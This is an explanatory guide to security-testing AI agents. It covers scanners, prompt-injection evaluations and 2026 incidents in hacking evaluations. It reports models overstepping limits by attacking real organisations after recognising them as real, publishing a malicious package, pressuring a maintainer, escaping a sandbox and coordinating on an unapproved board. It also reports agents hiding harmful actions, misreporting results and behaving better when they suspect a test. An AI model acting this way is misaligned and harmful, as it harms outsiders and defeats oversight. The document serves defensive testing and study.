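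The first scan of an existing project can produce a discouraging number of findings. Agent Audit reported 155 in CrewAI, a widely used agent framework. A builder can save the current findings as a baseline so that later scans report only new ones. This also hides every old fault, so someone has to review the baseline before approving it and should write down why each finding is acceptable. If the payment key from the invented file is in the baseline, later scans will not report it.

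A reviewer can also save the approved settings and compare each new version with them. The comparison only has to detect changes, not determine whether a setting is safe. If someone adds a refund tool to an agent that gives out opening hours, the comparison shows the addition even though the tool breaks no general rule.

An unchanged configuration file can still connect the agent to something new. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers in the public registry and found that about 41 percent had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may have been harmless rewording, but 370 servers had moved to a different host. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure how often the tools changed.

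Detecting such changes requires a baseline that includes what the server offers as well as its name. Agent Audit can connect to a running server and read its list of tools without calling any of them, and one of its rules reports changes since the baseline. But the owner of a server can change what a tool does without changing its description. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of a Cisco scanner that reads only the tool list. The scanner flagged 15.9 percent of sessions with a tampered server and 16.3 percent of sessions without one, so its warnings were no better than chance. It missed reworded malicious instructions as well as changes to the server's code.

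### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if few settings are bad. Suppose a company has 1,000 settings, 10 of which are bad, and a program detects 95 percent of the bad settings but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. On average, it would flag about 50 sound settings and about 10 bad ones.

| | Bad settings | Sound settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
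| Alert | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

On average, only 9.5 of the 59 alerts (16 percent) are real. Sound settings cause most of the alerts because there are 99 times as many of them as bad ones. If 100 of the 1,000 settings were bad, the same program would give 95 true alerts and 45 false ones, so 68 percent would be real. Precision on a benchmark full of faults is therefore a poor guide to precision in an ordinary project. Zhang and colleagues report 6 false alarms but not how many sound settings Agent Audit examined, so its false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from their test.

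In *After the Party* (2026), a static scanner of agent skills caught 21.7 percent of the bad skills and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the others, and 75 percent of its alerts were correct. These rates imply that about 39 percent of the skills in the test were bad. If only 1 percent were bad and the scanner's rates stayed the same, fewer than 5 percent of its alerts would be correct.

A check with 16 percent precision can still save work. At ten minutes per setting, a reviewer would need about 10 hours for the 59 alerts and about 167 hours for all 1,000 settings. But after a run of false alarms, the reviewer may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

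Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than detecting the last few faults does. If the hypothetical program's false-alarm rate fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, it would produce about 5 false alerts, and 66 percent of its alerts would be real. If it instead detected every fault but kept the 5 percent false-alarm rate, that share would rise only from 16 to 17 percent.

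Builders can also treat rules differently depending on how often their warnings are right. Kraishan checked 42 warnings of each of seven kinds by hand. Of the warnings about software packages without a fixed version, 93 percent were right, because the scanner only has to read the version number. Only 24 percent of the warnings about overly broad access and 17 percent of those about hostile commands were right. Whether these warnings are right depends on how the rest of the program uses a value. One person did all the labelling, but the differences are large enough to act on. A builder could let the version rule block a change automatically and have a person read the other warnings.

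Requiring several scanners to agree is less promising. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82 percent were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. The scanners look for different things, so ignoring warnings raised by only one scanner would also miss faults that only that scanner can detect.

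### What the files do not contain

A static check can find a broad permission more easily than it can determine whether the agent needs it. The slash in the invented file gives access to the whole disk, which is a fault because that agent reads only the returns policy, but an agent that makes backups may need that access. A check can also miss a narrow permission that the agent doesn't need, such as a payment tool with a £50 limit on an agent that only gives out opening hours.

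*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs identify permissions or tools that an agent doesn't need for its stated task, using 1,187 agent configurations. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of unneeded items found with the share of warnings that are right. Flagging every item scored 0.601, a set of simple rules scored 0.654, and a language model acting as judge scored 0.695. The scores imply that about 51 percent of the rules' warnings were right, compared with 43 percent when flagging everything.

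Even these modest results may be too favourable. In several of the sources, language models had decided which items were unneeded, and another model may tend to make the same choices. In one source, the item the agent needed always came first, so a rule based only on order found all 510 unneeded items without a mistake.

Static checks also can't determine what the model will do. AgentFlow can show that a customer's text could reach the email tool, but not how often the model would follow an instruction hidden in that text. A tester has to run the agent to measure that rate, which may change when the builder switches models, even if every permission stays the same.

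Other companies hold some of the most important settings. The shop's configuration contains a key for the payment service, but the service stores the key's permissions. A key that can only look up payments may look just like one that can refund them. AgentSecGraph records an operation's privileges only when the source code declares them, and it found no such declaration for any of the 23,866 operations.

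The open database at Moltbook had the same problem. A scan of the website's code alone could have found the key but not the missing access rules, because those belonged in the database at Supabase. For each outside service, the reviewer has to check the rights stored there, either by signing in as an administrator or by having a program query the service, and compare them with the agent's purpose.

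## Testing the assembled agent by running it

A run-time test gives the assembled agent a task, lets it act and checks what it did. It can show how the model behaves and what the rights stored in outside services allow, which a static check leaves unknown. Run-time tests take longer than static checks, and a single run proves little because the agent may respond differently to the same request.

Builders can't take all their tests from published research, because it has focused more on agents' inputs than on their actions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security. About 66 percent dealt with input threats, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7 percent with action threats, such as tool misuse.

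### Testing the version that will ship

The tester should run the exact configuration that customers will use, with the same model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, filters and host software. Matching the underlying model may not be enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. A test of one may not predict what the other will refuse.

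Some host software also switches models during use. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about that system card, points out that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests happened on the fallback model, which takes over when the safeguards are triggered. A builder who tested only the main model would have missed them all. Testers should therefore record which model handled each request and include some requests that trigger the fallback.

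Each run also needs the same starting point, with the database restored and the agent's memory emptied. Otherwise, a wrongful refund in one run can make the order ineligible in the next, and the agent will seem to have improved.

### Changing one setting at a time

When an agent fails a test, the tester has to find out whether the fault is in the configuration or the model. Testers usually do this by changing one setting and repeating the test with everything else, including the model, kept the same.

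Take the shop's agent for questions about holidays and shifts, which quoted a colleague's payslip to a warehouse worker. Suppose a tester signs in as the worker and asks the same question 20 times under each of four configurations, with these invented results:

| Model | Credentials for the document store | Runs in which the agent requests the payslip | Runs in which the store hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
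| A | Builder's | 18 | 18 |
| A | User's | 18 | 0 |
| B | Builder's | 6 | 6 |
| B | User's | 6 | 0 |

Changing the credentials stops all the leaks with either model, so the fault is in the configuration. Switching from model A to model B only cuts the leaks from 18 to 6, but a tester who tried nothing else could mistake that for a fix.

A model fault produces a different pattern. If the shop's agent issues refunds for undamaged goods, narrower credentials won't help, because the agent needs permission to issue refunds. The error rate will change only when the builder rewrites the instructions or switches models.

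The tester can also replace the model with a short script that makes a forbidden request, such as deleting a payment, through the agent's own connection. If the payment service accepts the request, the permission is too broad, however well the model has behaved. One attempt is usually enough, because the access rule produces the same result each time. Tests that use the model can miss the problem even after 100 runs if the model never tries to delete a payment.

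Changing one setting at a time can miss faults that overlap. Suppose the payslip can leak both through maker credentials and through a memory that all employees share. Correcting either one alone leaves the other open, so neither correction seems to work. Testing every combination would find the problem, but ten on-off settings would require 1,024 configurations instead of the 11 needed for a baseline and ten single changes. A practical compromise is to test combinations only of settings that can lead to the same harm, which should appear in the reviewer's list of leak paths.

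The number of runs needed to detect a change depends on its size. Correcting a permission usually stops a leak that happened on nearly every run, and 20 runs are enough to detect that. A new system prompt might reduce the rate at which the model follows planted instructions from 20 to 10 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that drop takes about 200 runs of each version.

### What to test

The tests should cover ordinary work, misuse by people with few rights, and hostile text in the data that the agent retrieves. For the mail-order shop, they might include:

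| Situation | Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | A customer reports a broken £20 lamp | One £20 refund on that order and no other change |
| Ordinary task with room for error | An employee asks the agent to correct a duplicate payment | The genuine payment is still in the records |
| Misuse by a low-privilege user | A customer asks for another customer's address | The agent's account never opens that customer's record |
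| Hostile text | A delivery note contains an instruction to refund other orders | The customer gets the parcel's status, and the payment service receives no refund request |

Testing on ordinary tasks matters because an agent that refuses everything would pass all the security tests. It can also reveal destructive mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker, like the deletions at Amazon and at lifeof_jer's company.

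To test for misuse, the tester uses the account with the fewest rights that can still reach the agent, or no account if the agent doesn't require a login. The requests should be polite and direct, because most people who look up a colleague's pay or a neighbour's order won't use clever wording. The tester should also sign in as one customer, then as another, and ask the agent about the first customer to check whether the two accounts share a memory.

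To test how the agent handles hostile text, the tester plants an instruction in every place that outsiders can write to, then signs in as a genuine user and makes a routine request that leads the agent to read the instruction. Each test also needs a control run with harmless text in the same place, to check whether the hostile text caused the agent's action. *CT0* (2026) describes one scenario from a public test collection in which the automatic check reported a successful attack even after neutral text had replaced the hostile text.

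### Judging by actions

The agent's final message is weak evidence of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it in its reply to the user. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action, and a language model judged the reply.

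Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its replies concealed the action in about 53 percent of those cases. The published success rate of 8.5 percent counts only the concealed actions. A builder should use the 16 percent figure, because a wrongful refund costs the same whether or not the agent reports it. A tester who read only the replies would have missed about half of the harmful actions.

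An agent may also misreport its work when nobody is attacking it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 would take forbidden shortcuts in programming tasks. The model's explanations at first made it seem that the automatic grader had wrongly flagged it. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers in the solutions differed from those the model had reported.

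The tester should therefore compare the database before and after each run, and read the outgoing messages and each service's own log. These logs matter most for private data, since reading a payslip changes no records. The tester can also add an invented customer whose address contains a unique phrase, then search for that phrase in everything the agent sends out. This search takes little effort, though it can miss a reworded address.

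### AgentLens

Writing these tests by hand is slow, and a tester may miss a route through the software. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's source code, chooses routes worth testing and tries them on the running agent.

AgentLens first draws a graph of the agent's components, such as its tools, memory and connection to the model, with lines showing which components call, pass data to or control others. It then marks suspected weaknesses on the graph. Some come from public reports of flaws in similar software, and others from a coding agent that inspects the code using ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's list of agent risks. AgentLens also marks guardrails, such as filters, permission checks and human approvals, because they may stop an attack.

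The coding agent Aider has a mode in which one model plans a change and a second edits the files. AgentLens marked the handover as a suspected weakness because the code switches off a check on the first model's output. Whether this does harm depends on what input can reach the first model and what the second can do.

AgentLens then searches for paths that could carry an outsider's text to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It discards any path contained in another, and keeps one from each group with the same start, end and weaknesses. This saves time, but AgentLens could miss a working attack if a guardrail blocks the path it kept but not one it discarded.

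A priority score ranks the remaining paths:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

A path's severity is the total severity of its weaknesses. AgentLens divides both severity and length by the highest value among the remaining paths, so each runs from 0 to 1. The most severe path scores 0.40 even if it is the longest, while a path half as severe and a quarter as long scores 0.275. A team with little time can test the highest-scoring paths first. Lv and colleagues tested every remaining path, so the scores did not affect their results.

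To confirm a weakness, a language model writes a test input suited to the path and its guardrails, and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns. Several turns are needed because some operations become available only after earlier steps. AgentLens runs the conversation on the agent with the agent's normal defences in place and checks for a violation that the researchers defined beforehand. Security experts then review the findings.

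Lv and colleagues tested five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Lines of code | Components with a suspected weakness | Paths tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |
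| Total | 813,631 | 535 | 70 | 44 | 200 |

Sixty-three percent of the paths tested were confirmed vulnerabilities. AgentLens averaged 40 minutes per agent, and the largest agent took less time than the smallest. Lv and colleagues ran it on a 64-core server with Claude Opus 4.6 and do not report the cost of using the model.

AgentLens was compared with two other programs, Agent Audit and AgentFuzz, on Aider and on Langflow, a low-code product for building agents. Agent Audit only reads the code, while AgentFuzz runs the agent and tries to trigger a dangerous operation with a single prompt.

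| | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The comparison favours AgentLens somewhat, because AgentFuzz targets a narrower range of flaws and the developers of AgentLens ran the comparison. Still, the results on Aider show that finding call chains to dangerous operations is not enough, because AgentFuzz found 171 of them but none of the 30 prompts it generated reached such an operation.

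In a harder test, AgentLens found 15 of 20 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 on its own found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so AgentLens did not succeed just because the model remembered the published reports. Nobody knows how many flaws AgentLens missed in the five coding agents, since there is no complete list of their flaws.

Lv and colleagues also removed parts of AgentLens one at a time and repeated the test on Aider. AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities when they removed any one of the suspected weaknesses, the guardrails, the paths or the multi-turn conversations. When they kept the graph and regenerated the test inputs five times, it found an average of 7.2 vulnerabilities and never more than 8. Because the results varied, a second run may be worth the extra time. With a different model, GLM-5.2, AgentLens found 7.

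Twelve of the findings now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. How serious they are depends on how a builder uses the agent. In one, Aider fetched a web address without checking whether it belonged to the cloud service's internal network. The address was in a project file that an attacker could write, but the user in the test conversation also asked Aider to fetch it, and Aider asks the user to confirm. The test therefore shows that Aider lacks a check, but not that an attacker could succeed with the file alone.

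In another case, MetaGPT opened files outside its workspace when a user supplied their location. This may not matter much on a developer's own computer, where the user can open those files anyway. If colleagues share the agent on a server, it becomes a confused deputy, a program that can be led to use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Most of the 12 are flaws in code, which a builder can't correct by changing a setting, but the builder can often limit the damage, for instance by blocking internal addresses on the agent's network. In one of the others, Roo-Code sent a login code over an unencrypted connection with no hostile text involved, so a tester who tried only prompt injection would have missed it. AgentLens needs the agent's source code, so office staff who build an agent in a closed low-code product can't use it.

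### Prompt injection tests since 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran an influential early test. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each test gives an agent an ordinary task and plants a hostile instruction in the data it has to read. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well against earlier attacks.

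The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had held back, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. Since the model had not changed, the original 11 percent rate depended as much on the attacks used as on the agent.

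CAISI also repeated attacks with five different goals. The average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the goals must have differed greatly in difficulty. An average could be moderate even if one harmful action nearly always works, and CAISI recommends reporting the results for each action separately.

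Newer models resist much better, but the results vary widely with the model, the attack and where the hostile text is:

| Source | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Best new attack on one model | 81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts in the competition, by model | 0.5–8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Repeats of selected successful attacks, by model | 2.5–53% |

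In the red-teaming competition discussed in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI notes that participants broke every model and that more capable models were not always safer.

The fall from 81 percent to single digits exaggerates the progress. CAISI reported the success rate of its best attack, while the competition's rates include all participants' failed attempts and exclude most attacks that the agent's reply revealed. The repeats are a closer comparison because they used only attacks that had already worked against at least one model. Of these, 2.5 percent worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 percent against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. But most of the attacks had been written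 for other models, and those that had already worked against Claude Opus 4.5 did so again at least half the time. They also succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of attempts on the other models.

More recent results show a wide gap even between models from the same company. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used AI models to attack agents and adjust their methods over 150 attempts. Its scores appear to be the percentage of attacks that the defending model resisted. If so, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted only 3 to 17 percent, depending on the attacking model, while Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87 to 100 percent. The choice of model is therefore an important security setting for an agent that has to read strangers' text.

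Even recent models are vulnerable when hostile text arrives in a form that the agent has reason to trust. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested hostile content in skill packages. The attacks succeeded 61 to 84 percent of the time against GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, depending on the type of attack and its place in the package. A builder who tests an agent only with hostile emails and web pages would learn little about this risk.

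### What 100 clean runs prove

Suppose the tester runs the shop's agent 100 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If an agent's true failure rate were above about 3 percent, 100 test runs would all be clean less than 5 percent of the time. About 3 percent is therefore the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after 100 clean runs. For other numbers of clean runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number. If customers use the agent 10,000 times a day, a 3 percent failure rate means 300 failures a day.

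| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the test result, and the actual rate may be much lower. But an agent can also easily pass by luck. One that fails an average of once in 100 uses has a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-run test without a failure.

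Repeating a few tests many times gives less information than the table suggests. Suppose the 100 runs are ten repeats of each of ten requests, and the agent always handles a given request the same way. The tester has then learned about only ten requests, and the upper bound is 26 percent.

The daily figure also holds only if real uses resemble the tests. If all 100 runs contained hostile text, the 3 percent applies only to uses that contain hostile text. If one use in 1,000 does, 10,000 uses a day include about ten attacks, and a 3 percent failure rate means about one successful attack every three days.

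Even this estimate is optimistic, because attackers don't choose their text at random from the tester's collection. They look for text that works, try again after a failure, and reuse what succeeds. In CAISI's test, for example, a clean set of runs against the old attacks would have put an upper bound on the success rate of those attacks, but not of the new ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

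An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 150 attempts have a 53 percent chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent. In the competition, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and every attempt failed in the other 24. So the tester should measure both the success rate per attempt and how many harmful actions an attacker can eventually cause.

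A useful test gives the attacker, whether a person or a program, a fixed amount of time or number of attempts and lets them learn from each result. If 500 of these adaptive attempts fail to cause a wrongful refund, that is better evidence that the agent can resist an attacker of that skill than if 500 old attacks had failed. A better attacker might still succeed, which is a reason to limit the agent's permissions even when it passes every test.

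### Tools that always say yes

Developers often test an agent with mock tools, which return prepared answers and do nothing else. Mock tools use few resources and do no harm, but they can hide permission faults. A mock payment service might reply "refund complete" to any key, so the agent passes the test whether its real key can only issue small refunds or can delete every payment in the system.

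Mocks can also hide how an agent reacts when a service refuses a request. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, one agent searched for credentials after an authorisation error. A mock that never returns such an error would not reveal this behaviour.

AgentDojo's tools are simulated, and in the competition's tool-use scenarios a language model or prepared answers supplied the tool results. Giving every model the same tools makes sense for comparing models, but a builder can't use the scores to judge a particular agent's permissions. CAISI made one part of its test more realistic by giving the agent a real command line in an isolated container. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later competition that offered prizes for attacks on the host software that companies use in live agents.

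A builder can use mocks while first developing the agent's instructions, then repeat the tests with real services, invented records and separate test accounts. The test accounts need the same roles as the live ones, because tests with a more restricted account can miss excess rights on the live account. The tester should retrieve the rights of both accounts from each service and compare them. Tests with real services can do real damage, so the test environment needs its own precautions.

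### Models that suspect a test

Some models notice signs that they are in a test, such as customers with implausible names, and may then behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on AISI's findings. That figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on the possibility.

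Test awareness is a problem across companies and countries. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months. Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

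How much this changes behaviour is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 percent of test transcripts, Anthropic linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

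Peralice measured the effect directly with a programming task that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and it covers only one task and one unusually obvious clue. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough that builders have reason to check their own agents for the same effect.

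The shop's tester could do this by running the same tasks in two versions of the test environment. One would have obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User" and orders for £1.00. The other would have invented customers with ordinary names and plausible purchase histories. If the agent behaves worse in the realistic version, that result is the better guide to how it will behave after release. If it behaves the same in both, it may still have recognised both as tests.

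When an agent does something harmful in a test, the builder shouldn't excuse it just because the model thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

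A model that recognizes a test may request fewer wrongful refunds than it would in deployment, so the measured rate can be too low. Test awareness does not affect the result when a script takes the model's place and asks the payment service to delete a payment, because the service checks only the key and its rights.

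## Keeping the test environment from causing an incident

A test environment is the machines, network, prompts and accounts that testers use to run an agent. People can misconfigure it just as they can misconfigure the agent. Suppose the mail-order shop's tester copies the customer table into a test database and changes the names but forgets to change the email addresses. When the agent issues test refunds and emails real customers about them, the test has caused an incident even though the agent did exactly what the tester asked.

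In 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that their tests had affected outsiders. Most were tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a practice system so that testers can judge what it could do if misused. Few agent builders run such tests, but the same set-up errors can occur when testing any agent.

### An open connection at Anthropic's partner

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, concerns exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, the model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve secret information from another machine on the network. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood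 each other. Neither company noticed until late July.

After OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. The model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

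In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, exposed credentials that the model used to enter the company's database. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the application was real.

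Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside reviewer. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The total is now seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

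The outside reviewer is METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, covers all four incidents and gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR has not yet published any findings on the incidents. An October review by METR staff, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation and is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. METR (2026) has also done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

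### Access granted on purpose at AISI

The UK's AISI had a similar experience in the same month, but its agents were meant to have internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

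AISI found no resulting harm, so under a narrow definition most of this was a series of attempts, not an incident. One exception may involve a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI sells no models, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. The possibility that such disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful models, raised by commentators Out-Law mentions, therefore doesn't fit this case well.

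AISI had opened the connection so agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

Some prompts were also wrong. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that a configuration error marked the intended entry point as out of scope in several runs, so an agent that obeyed the prompt could not finish the task. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

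### Three causes that need different checks

In OpenAI's case, the test environment was supposed to be sealed, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the intrusion over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

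| Case | Internet access | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | Nobody checked the connection | Trying to reach the internet from the test machines |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Nobody reassessed the risk for newer models | Justifying the access again for each model and limiting it to listed addresses |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed, until the models exploited a flaw | The isolation software had an unknown weakness | Attacking the isolation beforehand and watching the runs |

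A reviewer who compared AISI's settings with its plan would have found no discrepancy, because the flaw was in the plan. A check of OpenAI's settings would presumably have shown a sealed environment.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004 percent, and 10 out of 122 is 8.2 percent. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but that doesn't mean AISI's tests were 2,000 times as dangerous.

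Every AISI run had internet access. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 counts runs in which a model could have obtained access, and the company has not published how many had an open connection. If 600 did, for example, six break-ins would be a rate of 1 percent.

Anthropic counted runs that gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, while AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, even if it failed. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might be zero or one.

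The runs were also not independent. One agent at AISI left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single run could cause several others to go wrong. Four of Anthropic's six runs repeated one exercise with the same unfortunate company name. Adding the fourth incident doesn't produce a better rate. It came from transcripts that the first search had missed, so 7 out of 141,006 would be wrong. The 481 million transcripts in the second search aren't a suitable denominator either, because they include a lot of work unrelated to hacking.

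### How much configuration explains

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the host software and environment around the model. On this view, the models had been ordered to attack and falsely assured that nothing around them was real, so they behaved roughly as a person might have in their place. Willison takes a similar view of the AISI case. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and their safety filters were disabled.

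Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. By September, however, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It described two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

Part of the evidence comes from restarting Mythos 5 from points in its transcript after editing what it had just seen. At one point, when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs either way. Only an explicit notice that the server was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time. If the false prompt had been the whole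 explanation, signs short of that notice should have changed its behavior more.

Comparing models in the same set-up also suggests that the model affects how often harm occurs. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Before doing harm, the models also concluded, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

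AISI's results show a similar difference between models on the live internet. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. The other 112 of the 122 runs stayed in scope with the same open connection and the same filters off, so it is unlikely that these settings made the attacks inevitable.

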